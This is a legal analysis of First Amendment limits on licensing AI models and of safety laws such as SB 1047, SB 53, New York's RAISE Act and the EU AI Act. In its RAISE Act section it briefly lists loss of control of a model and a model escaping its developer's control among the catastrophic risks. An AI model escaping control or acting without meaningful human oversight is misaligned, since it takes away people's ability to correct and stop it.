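Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield developed the argument in their joint 2024 Lawfare article, though they disagreed about whether the bill they were defending, California's SB 1047, was good policy. They point out that nobody writes or reads the weights. An automated process sets them, and leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. The three argue that a safety rule restricts weights because of what people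 can do with them, just as a state can ban outdoor fires in a drought even if the ban temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

The fire ban comparison fits the law's purpose but not its procedure. A fire ban covers everybody, and no official decides whose fire may go ahead. Licensing models requires officials to judge each one, which is the kind of discretion that worried Fletcher. She contrasted the export rules with building permits, which officials could in theory use against a newspaper but rarely have occasion to.

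Whether people can read the weights may also matter less than these authors suggest. The joint article relies on the idea that expression should convey a particular message that an audience is likely to understand. But the *Junger* judges cited a Supreme Court opinion that says the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and neither has much of a message. Function is the better ground for treating weights differently, because people do look at Pollock's paintings, while hardly anybody downloads weights except to run the model.

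Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model. The government could not ban a video game just because it comes as unreadable object code, since players have a right to the game itself, and the same reasoning might apply to weights. He answered in 2024 that most users reach models such as ChatGPT over the internet and don't need the weights. That answer has since become weaker. Vagle wrote in October 2026 that open-weight models were surging in popularity in the United States, and a hospital or a researcher who must keep data on their own computers may have no good substitute for them.

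### The case that weights are speech

Paradis doubts that illegibility matters at all. Nobody can read the marks on a CD without a machine, yet the music on it is still speech. Weights result from training on books, articles and conversations, which are all speech too, and he asks where in this process the protection disappears.

Paradis also says that people shape a model more than the image of a robot devouring the internet suggests. Engineers choose the training texts and how much weight to give each kind. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, even if they use algorithms. Paradis thinks that choosing the texts for a language model deserves the same protection.

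Paradis's comparison of weights to a CD is imperfect, because a CD plays a recording that somebody decided to publish, while weights can produce endless texts that nobody chose, including texts that contradict one another. Paradis admits this difference and says only that it is not important under existing law.

The bigger problem with Paradis's argument is that even if weights are pure speech, strict scrutiny would not apply to every rule about them, because courts use the milder test for restrictions that don't depend on content. A rule on guarding weights against theft, for example, doesn't depend on what the weights express. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a law about a model's size, as he would to one about the resolution of an image, but he needs to give more argument for this.

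He is much more convincing about laws that control the opinions a model expresses. Chinese regulators inspect training data and test answers to check that models express approved ideas. An American law of that kind should fail, and the joint article reaches the same conclusion about a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The two sides disagree about safety rules.

### Outputs, readers and agents

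Testing a model for dangerous abilities usually means examining its outputs, so a licence could be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge even if weights are not speech. Salib (2024) argues that outputs are not protected speech either, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a chatbot writes. In the joint article's examples, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle when both the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree.

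Salib accepts that effective safety rules must limit what AI systems can "say". This makes it hard to argue that such rules concern only what a model does, because when a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, the explanation is the dangerous act. The argument for regulation then depends on the claim that outputs aren't speech, or that this kind of speech is unprotected.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, begins with the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Six years earlier it had overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, reasoning that sellers who must answer for every book on their shelves will stock fewer, leaving the public less to read. Barthold concludes that people have a right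 to receive what a chatbot writes, regardless of who or what counts as the author, and that the government may not evade that right by pressuring the company.

He adds that AI companies make editorial choices. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He rejects the idea that a chatbot is merely a product. A book is also a product, he argues, but product safety law covers its physical defects, not its content.

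The only judge Barthold discusses who has ruled on chatbot text doubted that it was speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, rejected the company's First Amendment argument for dismissing the case, writing that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech. She relied on a remark by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody*, who had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Barthold objects that Barrett was only asking a question. He also notes that Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land, and thinks nobody could say how much human choice is enough to make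 something speech.

The argument from readers' rights is hard to dismiss, and the joint article accepts a version of it, but it does not show that every output has full protection. The bookseller won because the law punished him whether or not he knew what was in the book, and the Court did not say that the book itself was lawful. As Paradis notes, appeals courts have allowed governments to punish people for distributing instructions for making drugs or hiring a killer. Those punishments came after the fact, so they do not prove that a licence would be lawful. But they suggest that some outputs belong to an unprotected class, and Brennan thought the *Freedman* system suited such material. However, blocking the weights would also block millions of harmless answers from the same model.

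Barthold's argument also covers less of what models do now than when they mainly chatted. If a model working as an agent sends commands to break into a server, nobody is reading its output, so a restriction would violate no reader's rights. Barthold also accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity. A release rule that tested only for autonomous hacking would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that tested what a chatbot will explain.

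Byrne (2026) argues more broadly in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that writing software without criminal intent is "as a general rule, protected expression". Byrne, a lawyer whose clients are fighting foreign internet regulators, was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development and give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Amodei had cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Byrne replies that accounting fraud, unlike speech, is not a constitutional right. He expects the evaluators to behave like GARM, the advertising industry's safety group, which the House Judiciary Committee accused of pressing Twitter to silence people.

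The Bernstein majority would not have gone this far, since they wrote that much software is surely not expressive. An evaluator who watches and reports also doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Byrne's worry about informal pressure is more reasonable, because a company that depends on good reports may abandon a lawful release even if no one orders it to.

### Writing a licence before the courts decide

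No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. Trevino and Nikolich were still exploring the question in *Securing the Weights* (April 2026), and in October Vagle called the answer unclear. *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* all concerned code that a person had written, and *Garcia* concerned a chatbot's words rather than its weights.

Mark still expects approval rules to survive. He wants courts to treat them as administrative prior restraints, which, as with film licensing, are lawful if the procedure is fair enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published his paper, calls it a starting point because the subject is outside the institute's expertise. Vagle similarly advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system, but does not predict what courts will decide.

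*Bernstein* gives some support to this approach. Fletcher never decided whether the export rules depended on content, because she thought a licence with no limits on official discretion was unlawful either way. The Supreme Court later made licensing easier for governments in the Chicago parks case of 2002, holding that a permit system that does not depend on content need not follow *Freedman* in full. But it still required clear standards and review by a court. The encryption rules had neither, so they would probably fail today too.

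A legislature would therefore give up little by writing definite criteria, a deadline and a right to go to court into an AI licence. These safeguards would give the law a chance of surviving if judges decided that weights were speech, and would make the process fairer for developers even if they didn't. The most burdensome safeguard would be requiring the agency to prove its case, because the evidence on rare disasters is thin. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less hopeful and thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

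### Foreign equivalents and weights that nobody can recall

Even a lawful licensing requirement may be pointless if people can get the same thing abroad. For this reason, the Commerce Department's rules in the 1990s made an exception for most software already available from foreign sources, but not for encryption. An American could therefore need permission to post encryption code that foreigners already had or could type in from a printed book.

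The same objection returned in July 2026 with the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter against limits on open weights, organised by the chip company Nvidia, and talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Stout argues that the government was targeting the wrong thing, because its complaints were about smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued instead that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout disputes this, and even if Ball is right, his argument would do little to justify a safety licence.

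A ban on downloading Kimi K3 would also raise the issue in the postcard case, which is Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. To defend the ban, the government could cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, though Barthold thinks that decision was wrong.

Foreign availability was a stronger objection to the encryption rules than it is to an AI licence. Any competent cryptographer could write something like Snuffle in a few pages, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and few organisations outside the United States have enough of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, and restricting them raises no serious question about speech.

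How much a licence achieves depends on how much more the American model can do than foreign open-weight models. If it is three months ahead of the best of them, refusing permission to publish its weights keeps the extra abilities from criminals for about three months. If it is only as good as Kimi K3, refusal keeps nothing from them and leaves American users with the Chinese model. The *Junger* judges said a restriction on speech must "in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way", and a developer could cite Kimi K3 in court as evidence that a refusal would not.

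Supporters of a check before release reply that a developer can publish a wrongly delayed model later, but nobody can recall weights that were wrongly published. This reason for checking in advance is much weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because an order to switch it off would still work.

Released model weights are hard to recall, but so are books and source code, which American law presumes people may publish. The permanence of a release can justify requiring a licence only if there is also good reason to expect serious harm. The argument from permanence is strongest for the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability and weakens with each later one, because an American agency cannot recall models that are already out, such as Kimi K3. Officials who wanted to hold back only that first model would have to identify it through pre-release tests,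 which may miss the ability.

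## California's SB 1047 and certification before training

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield defended it that year. Under the original bill, a developer would determine before training a model whether it could certify the model as safe. Both houses passed the bill in late August without the certificate, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents called the bill a prior restraint on code, though almost no version made a developer wait for someone else's consent.

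### Which models and which harms

The final text covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener believed that the largest models of the time had used only about 10^25 operations, so he was aiming at models that did not exist yet. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

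The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had no dollar threshold. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if the developer had found a way to train it with less computing power. But the committee agreed with industry that this definition was unclear, since nobody had settled which performance tests counted. By June, amendments had removed the performance test and added the $100 million threshold.

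The final text defined "critical harm" as any of the following, if a model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person
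- other harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. A developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answer.

### One developer under the early and final texts

Under the April text of the bill, a company planning to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million, had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after other people had modified it. A hazardous capability was one that made a critical harm significantly easier to cause.

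With no model to test yet, the company could make the determination if the new model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination. A company trying to build the best model in the world could hardly meet that condition. A company that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but did not need the Division's approval.

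Our company would probably have had to take the other route. Before training, it would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and send the Division a written safety protocol. It could then have started training, again without anyone's consent, unless the company itself judged that an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After training, the developer had to test the model and could make the safety determination then. If the tests did not allow that determination, the developer could still release the model with safeguards, unless it found an unreasonable risk. Nobody had to approve the release, but the developer then had to certify every year that it was complying with the law.

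By June the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and extended the penalty of perjury to the yearly certification. The developer now had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous, but the text explicitly did not require certainty.

The California Legislature passed the final text in August. Under it, the same company had nothing to certify before training, and none of its remaining duties required anyone's consent. It still needed security, a way to shut the model down, and a written protocol, which it had to publish with any sensitive parts removed. It also had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. From 2026, an outside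 auditor would check its compliance every year.

The company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, also had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The first statement was due within 30 days after the model's release, so it could not delay the launch. It had to include the harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked compliance. The officer did not have to certify that the model was safe.

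The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) includes amendments that would have required a developer, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The same document says the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". No official would have reviewed the model, but an auditor who refused the certificate could have blocked its use or release as effectively as a licenser. The final text kept the audits but did not make release depend on them.

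Under the April text, the state could also ask a judge to order a developer to stop, or even to delete a model's weights, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The final text kept a similar condition for the largest fines but not for injunctions, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block a release because the risk was unreasonable, before the model had hurt anyone. The fines would have reached 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that used $200 million of computing power.

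### The objections in 2024

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22". They argued that a developer had to show a model was safe before training it, but could not show this without training it. This misread the text, which only required a developer to determine whether it could make a finding of safety. The committee replied that developers could train their models either way, and that most developers probably could not make the finding beforehand. This answered the objection, but it also meant that the certificate would rarely have applied to the most advanced models.

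Critics had a stronger case against the threat of perjury charges. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, notes that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. It argues that developers would have had to foresee anything a user of any app built on their model might do. An *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, says the penalty had applied only to intentional lies and that the legislature had removed it by August. The April version of the bill also protected developers who made an honest mistake before training, reported it in time and stopped operating the model until they complied.

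That is a fair reply to the claim that a wrong prediction would be a crime. However, California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement the speaker does not know to be true as if he knew it to be false. A careful officer would therefore have qualified every sentence, and the state would have learned little from the certificate.

Chamber of Progress also quotes an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. A hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball thought the developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The example shows how hard it is to foresee misuse, but it is a weak argument against this bill, because the bill covered only abilities that made a disaster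 significantly easier to cause, and many other programs and people can write a plausible email.

The trade group objected that SB 1047 imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech, "in this case, code". No court has settled whether model weights are speech, but even if they are, most of the bill was not a prior restraint. A developer could train and release a model without applying to anyone, though it might have to defend its decision later. This is closer to Blackstone's rule than to a printer's licence. The objection applies much better to the proposed auditor's certificate and the final text's injunctions. To grant an injunction, a judge would have had to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant for a model that had done no harm, and Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case requires far more than an unreasonable risk.

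Developers of open-weight models had a more practical complaint about liability. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Chamber of Progress, said they would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The April text did require developers to consider what outside experts could make a model do by modifying it. Its broad definition of a full shutdown might also have covered copies on other people's computers.

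The legislature later limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and the Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The original developer still had to test for dangerous modifications and take reasonable care to prevent them, which is harder when it cannot monitor the model's use or withdraw it. The bill would therefore have discouraged some open releases, but mainly because they carry a risk that closed ones don't. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, since removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less.

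The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Wiener and his allies argued that it would affect only a handful of very large developers. The Senate committee noted that seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. Chamber of Progress said the bill made companies write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok, but several heads of those companies had signed a public statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The companies' promises to the White House do not show that the legal duty was harmless, because a court would have decided what counted as reasonable care, while companies interpret their own promises.

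### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic tasks of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

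Prior restraint was not among these reasons. The objection about size resembled one the trade associations had made to the Senate in April. It has some force, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. The April text's performance test would have partly addressed it by covering cheaper models with the same general abilities, but the legislature had dropped that test for a clearer and narrower rule.

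Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold cannot have been his whole objection. The larger change is that SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly address Smith's worry about the period before release, but they do not stop a company from using the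 models.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This is a milder answer to the problem of perjury, because a company that makes a reasonable, honest mistake about its model doesn't break the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of weights or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. The public cannot get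 the incident reports through the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The state opened its registration website in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Attorney General had set up a team to enforce the law.

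| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty when releasing a model | Assess it, add safeguards and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report | Publish a report |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required | None required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

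The figures for the RAISE Act fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the act's main duties cover. Under SB 1047, the smallest developer covered could have faced a fine of up to about $10 million for a first violation. AEI sees transparency as a way of holding developers to their own commitments, but the RAISE Act fines would do little to stop a large company from breaking one.

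### When the state makes a company speak

These laws avoid most of the prior restraint objection because no release has to wait for an official's approval. But they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for such laws.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law requires someone to say something. If the speech is commercial, a court may use the milder *Central Hudson* test, under which the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. The test that is easiest for the state to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a case about advertising. It allows the state to require statements that are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not too burdensome.

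Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court rejected a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked a law that made social media companies report how they moderate topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. It upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about frontier models.

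The first test for AI is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. California has since told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

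A ruling on climate disclosure may be a better guide to how courts would treat a safety statement. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided which parts of two California laws the state could enforce while a lawsuit against them continued. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment, one to report indirect emissions from suppliers and customers and the other to publish a report on the company's financial risks from climate change.

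FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that in January the judges tested the distinction between standardised facts and reports that depend on a company's judgement. The ruling roughly follows that distinction. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has yet to decide the merits and that either side may ask for a rehearing. If the ruling stands, courts would probably treat some parts of a signed safety statement differently from others.

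| What the developer has to state | Closest earlier dispute | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tests it ran and what they found | A company's own emissions | Good |
| What its existing safety policy is | Existing moderation policies, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could require | Good |
| What other people might do with its model | Emissions from suppliers and customers | Doubtful |
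| How likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe | Reports on climate risk and on harm to children | Poor |
| That its model is safe | Disputed warnings about cancer | Poor |

By this reasoning, the statement required by the final version of SB 1047 was vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it asked an officer to assess possible harms and the chance that the company's precautions would fail. The statement would have gone to the Attorney General rather than the public, but that might not have protected it, since the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reports about children even though they were also for the state. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires companies to publish raise the same problem, although those companies have already written frameworks that commit them to assessing such risks.

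Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. A statement that a company has followed its own safety framework fits this advice, and Anthropic proposed roughly this in July 2025. But a company with a weak framework could truthfully sign such a statement, so the statements that are easiest to defend in court may provide the least information about whether a model is dangerous.

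A legislature might have somewhat more success asking a developer to explain why it decided to release a model. The developer would then be giving its own opinion rather than one written by the state. In 2023 a federal appeals court applied *Zauderer* to a rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, which also required them to state a judgement. The court rejected the free-speech objection, though it struck down the rule on other grounds.

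A company that wins a compelled-speech case no longer has to make the statement, and it can keep its model on sale during the case. But if the law makes signing the statement a condition of release, a developer that refuses has to keep its model off the market, and can raise a prior restraint objection as well as the compelled-speech one.

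## Rules already in force in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, includes a safety certificate like the one California removed from SB 1047 before passing the bill. Companies that sell certain AI products will have to sign a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements. Developers of the most advanced models must already explain to the EU in writing why the risks are acceptable, though they don't have to wait for a reply before releasing the models. Chinese officials test public chatbots before launch, and many of the test questions are about politics.

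### How a company certifies a high-risk system

The declaration applies to "high-risk" systems, a category based mostly on a system's purpose rather than its capability. The category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and identifying people by their faces. It also covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

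These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A company that launches software for ranking job applicants in the European Union in 2028 will first have to design it to meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It will also need internal procedures for keeping the product compliant, and technical documents detailed enough for an authority to check its work. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires only "internal control" for hiring software, which means the company checks its own procedures and documents without an outside body.

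Next, someone at the company signs the declaration of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Article 47*, the declaration must identify the system and state that it meets the requirements. The company keeps it for ten years and sends the authorities a copy if they ask. The company assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. Annex V of the Act, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, requires the signatory's name and job. The company can start selling the product once it has added the CE mark and registered the product in an EU database, even if no official has read any of the documents.

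A company can decide for itself that a system isn't high-risk, even if its use is on the list of high-risk uses, as long as the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must also register it. The authorities can ask to see the reasons.

A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, but the German engineering association VDE notes an exception for changes that the company planned and documented beforehand. The exception partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry that AI products change too quickly for approval to keep up. It helps most with routine updates, because a frontier developer often can't predict what a new round of training will do.

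### When an outside body takes part

Some systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. Among the listed uses, this affects only biometric systems, which identify people, sort them into categories or read their emotions from physical data. The maker of such a system can do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If these don't exist, or the company has followed only part of them, a notified body has to examine its procedures and documents. A public supervisory authority does this examination when the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities.

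If no standard exists, a company that would otherwise only have to make a statement may need someone else's consent. This is sensible, because a company's signature means little if nobody has defined what it is signing. But it leaves companies dependent on standards committees they don't control.

For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product law, which also covers the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself require an outside body to assess it. A manufacturer that can normally assess its own product by following product standards may still do so, provided it has also followed standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

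The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, responsible for assessing some systems before sale. These are high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and that a company has built on its own general-purpose model or put into a very large online platform. The Commission must assign the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf at the company's expense. Once the duties apply, if OpenAI built an emotion-reading product on one of its GPT models and no standard covered it, OpenAI would need a certificate issued on the Commission's behalf to sell the product in the EU. This is the closest the Act comes to licensing a frontier developer, but the underlying model would not need a certificate.

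### What the delay shows about premature rules

In the Omnibus, lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and on governments that had been slow to set up authorities and assessment procedures. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing reporting that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their official contact point for market supervision by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

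This is good evidence for critics who say that governments require certification before anyone can do it properly. The Center for American Entrepreneurship made the same objection to mandatory audits in Illinois. The EU set a compliance date before the standards were ready, so companies that prepared early had to guess what the standards would require, while those that waited saved money. Lawmakers conceded that the burden was "heavier than expected". Most of the duties they postponed involved only self-assessment, which suggests that even a signed statement can be a serious burden if nobody knows what counts as compliance.

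However, lawmakers kept nearly all of the requirements and left the duties for the most advanced models on schedule. Those duties rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in nine months, with comments from companies and others. The comparison suggests that a rule is premature mainly when the test it relies on isn't ready, regardless of how strict the rule is.

Delay also has drawbacks, some of them permanent, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. One lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 may never have to certify that version. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

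### What a frontier developer must send the Commission

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe explains that a model falls into this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

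The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but unless it proves this to the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The article sets no waiting period for training or release. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

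According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The code of practice gives more, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act, but most of the relevant developers have signed.

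A developer that follows the code first writes a framework that sets out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each level. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If they aren't, it may not go ahead. The developer writes the criteria for this decision, and no official takes part in it.

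By the day of release, the developer owes the AI Office a Model Report, with nothing blacked out except for reasons of national security. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test
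- any available reports by outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months

A developer acting in good faith can send the AI Office a shorter interim report when it releases a model and the full report, including the full test results, up to 15 business days later. Developers normally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

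This is the most demanding safety attestation now in force for frontier models. SB 53 requires only a published report with a summary of the risk assessments. The duty to say when the justification would fail is especially useful because it gives the AI Office specific conditions to check later. An American court might well reject a law that compelled such a report, because the company would have to state its judgement about disputed risks.

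### Consent afterwards

A model doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can act against it afterwards. Its powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

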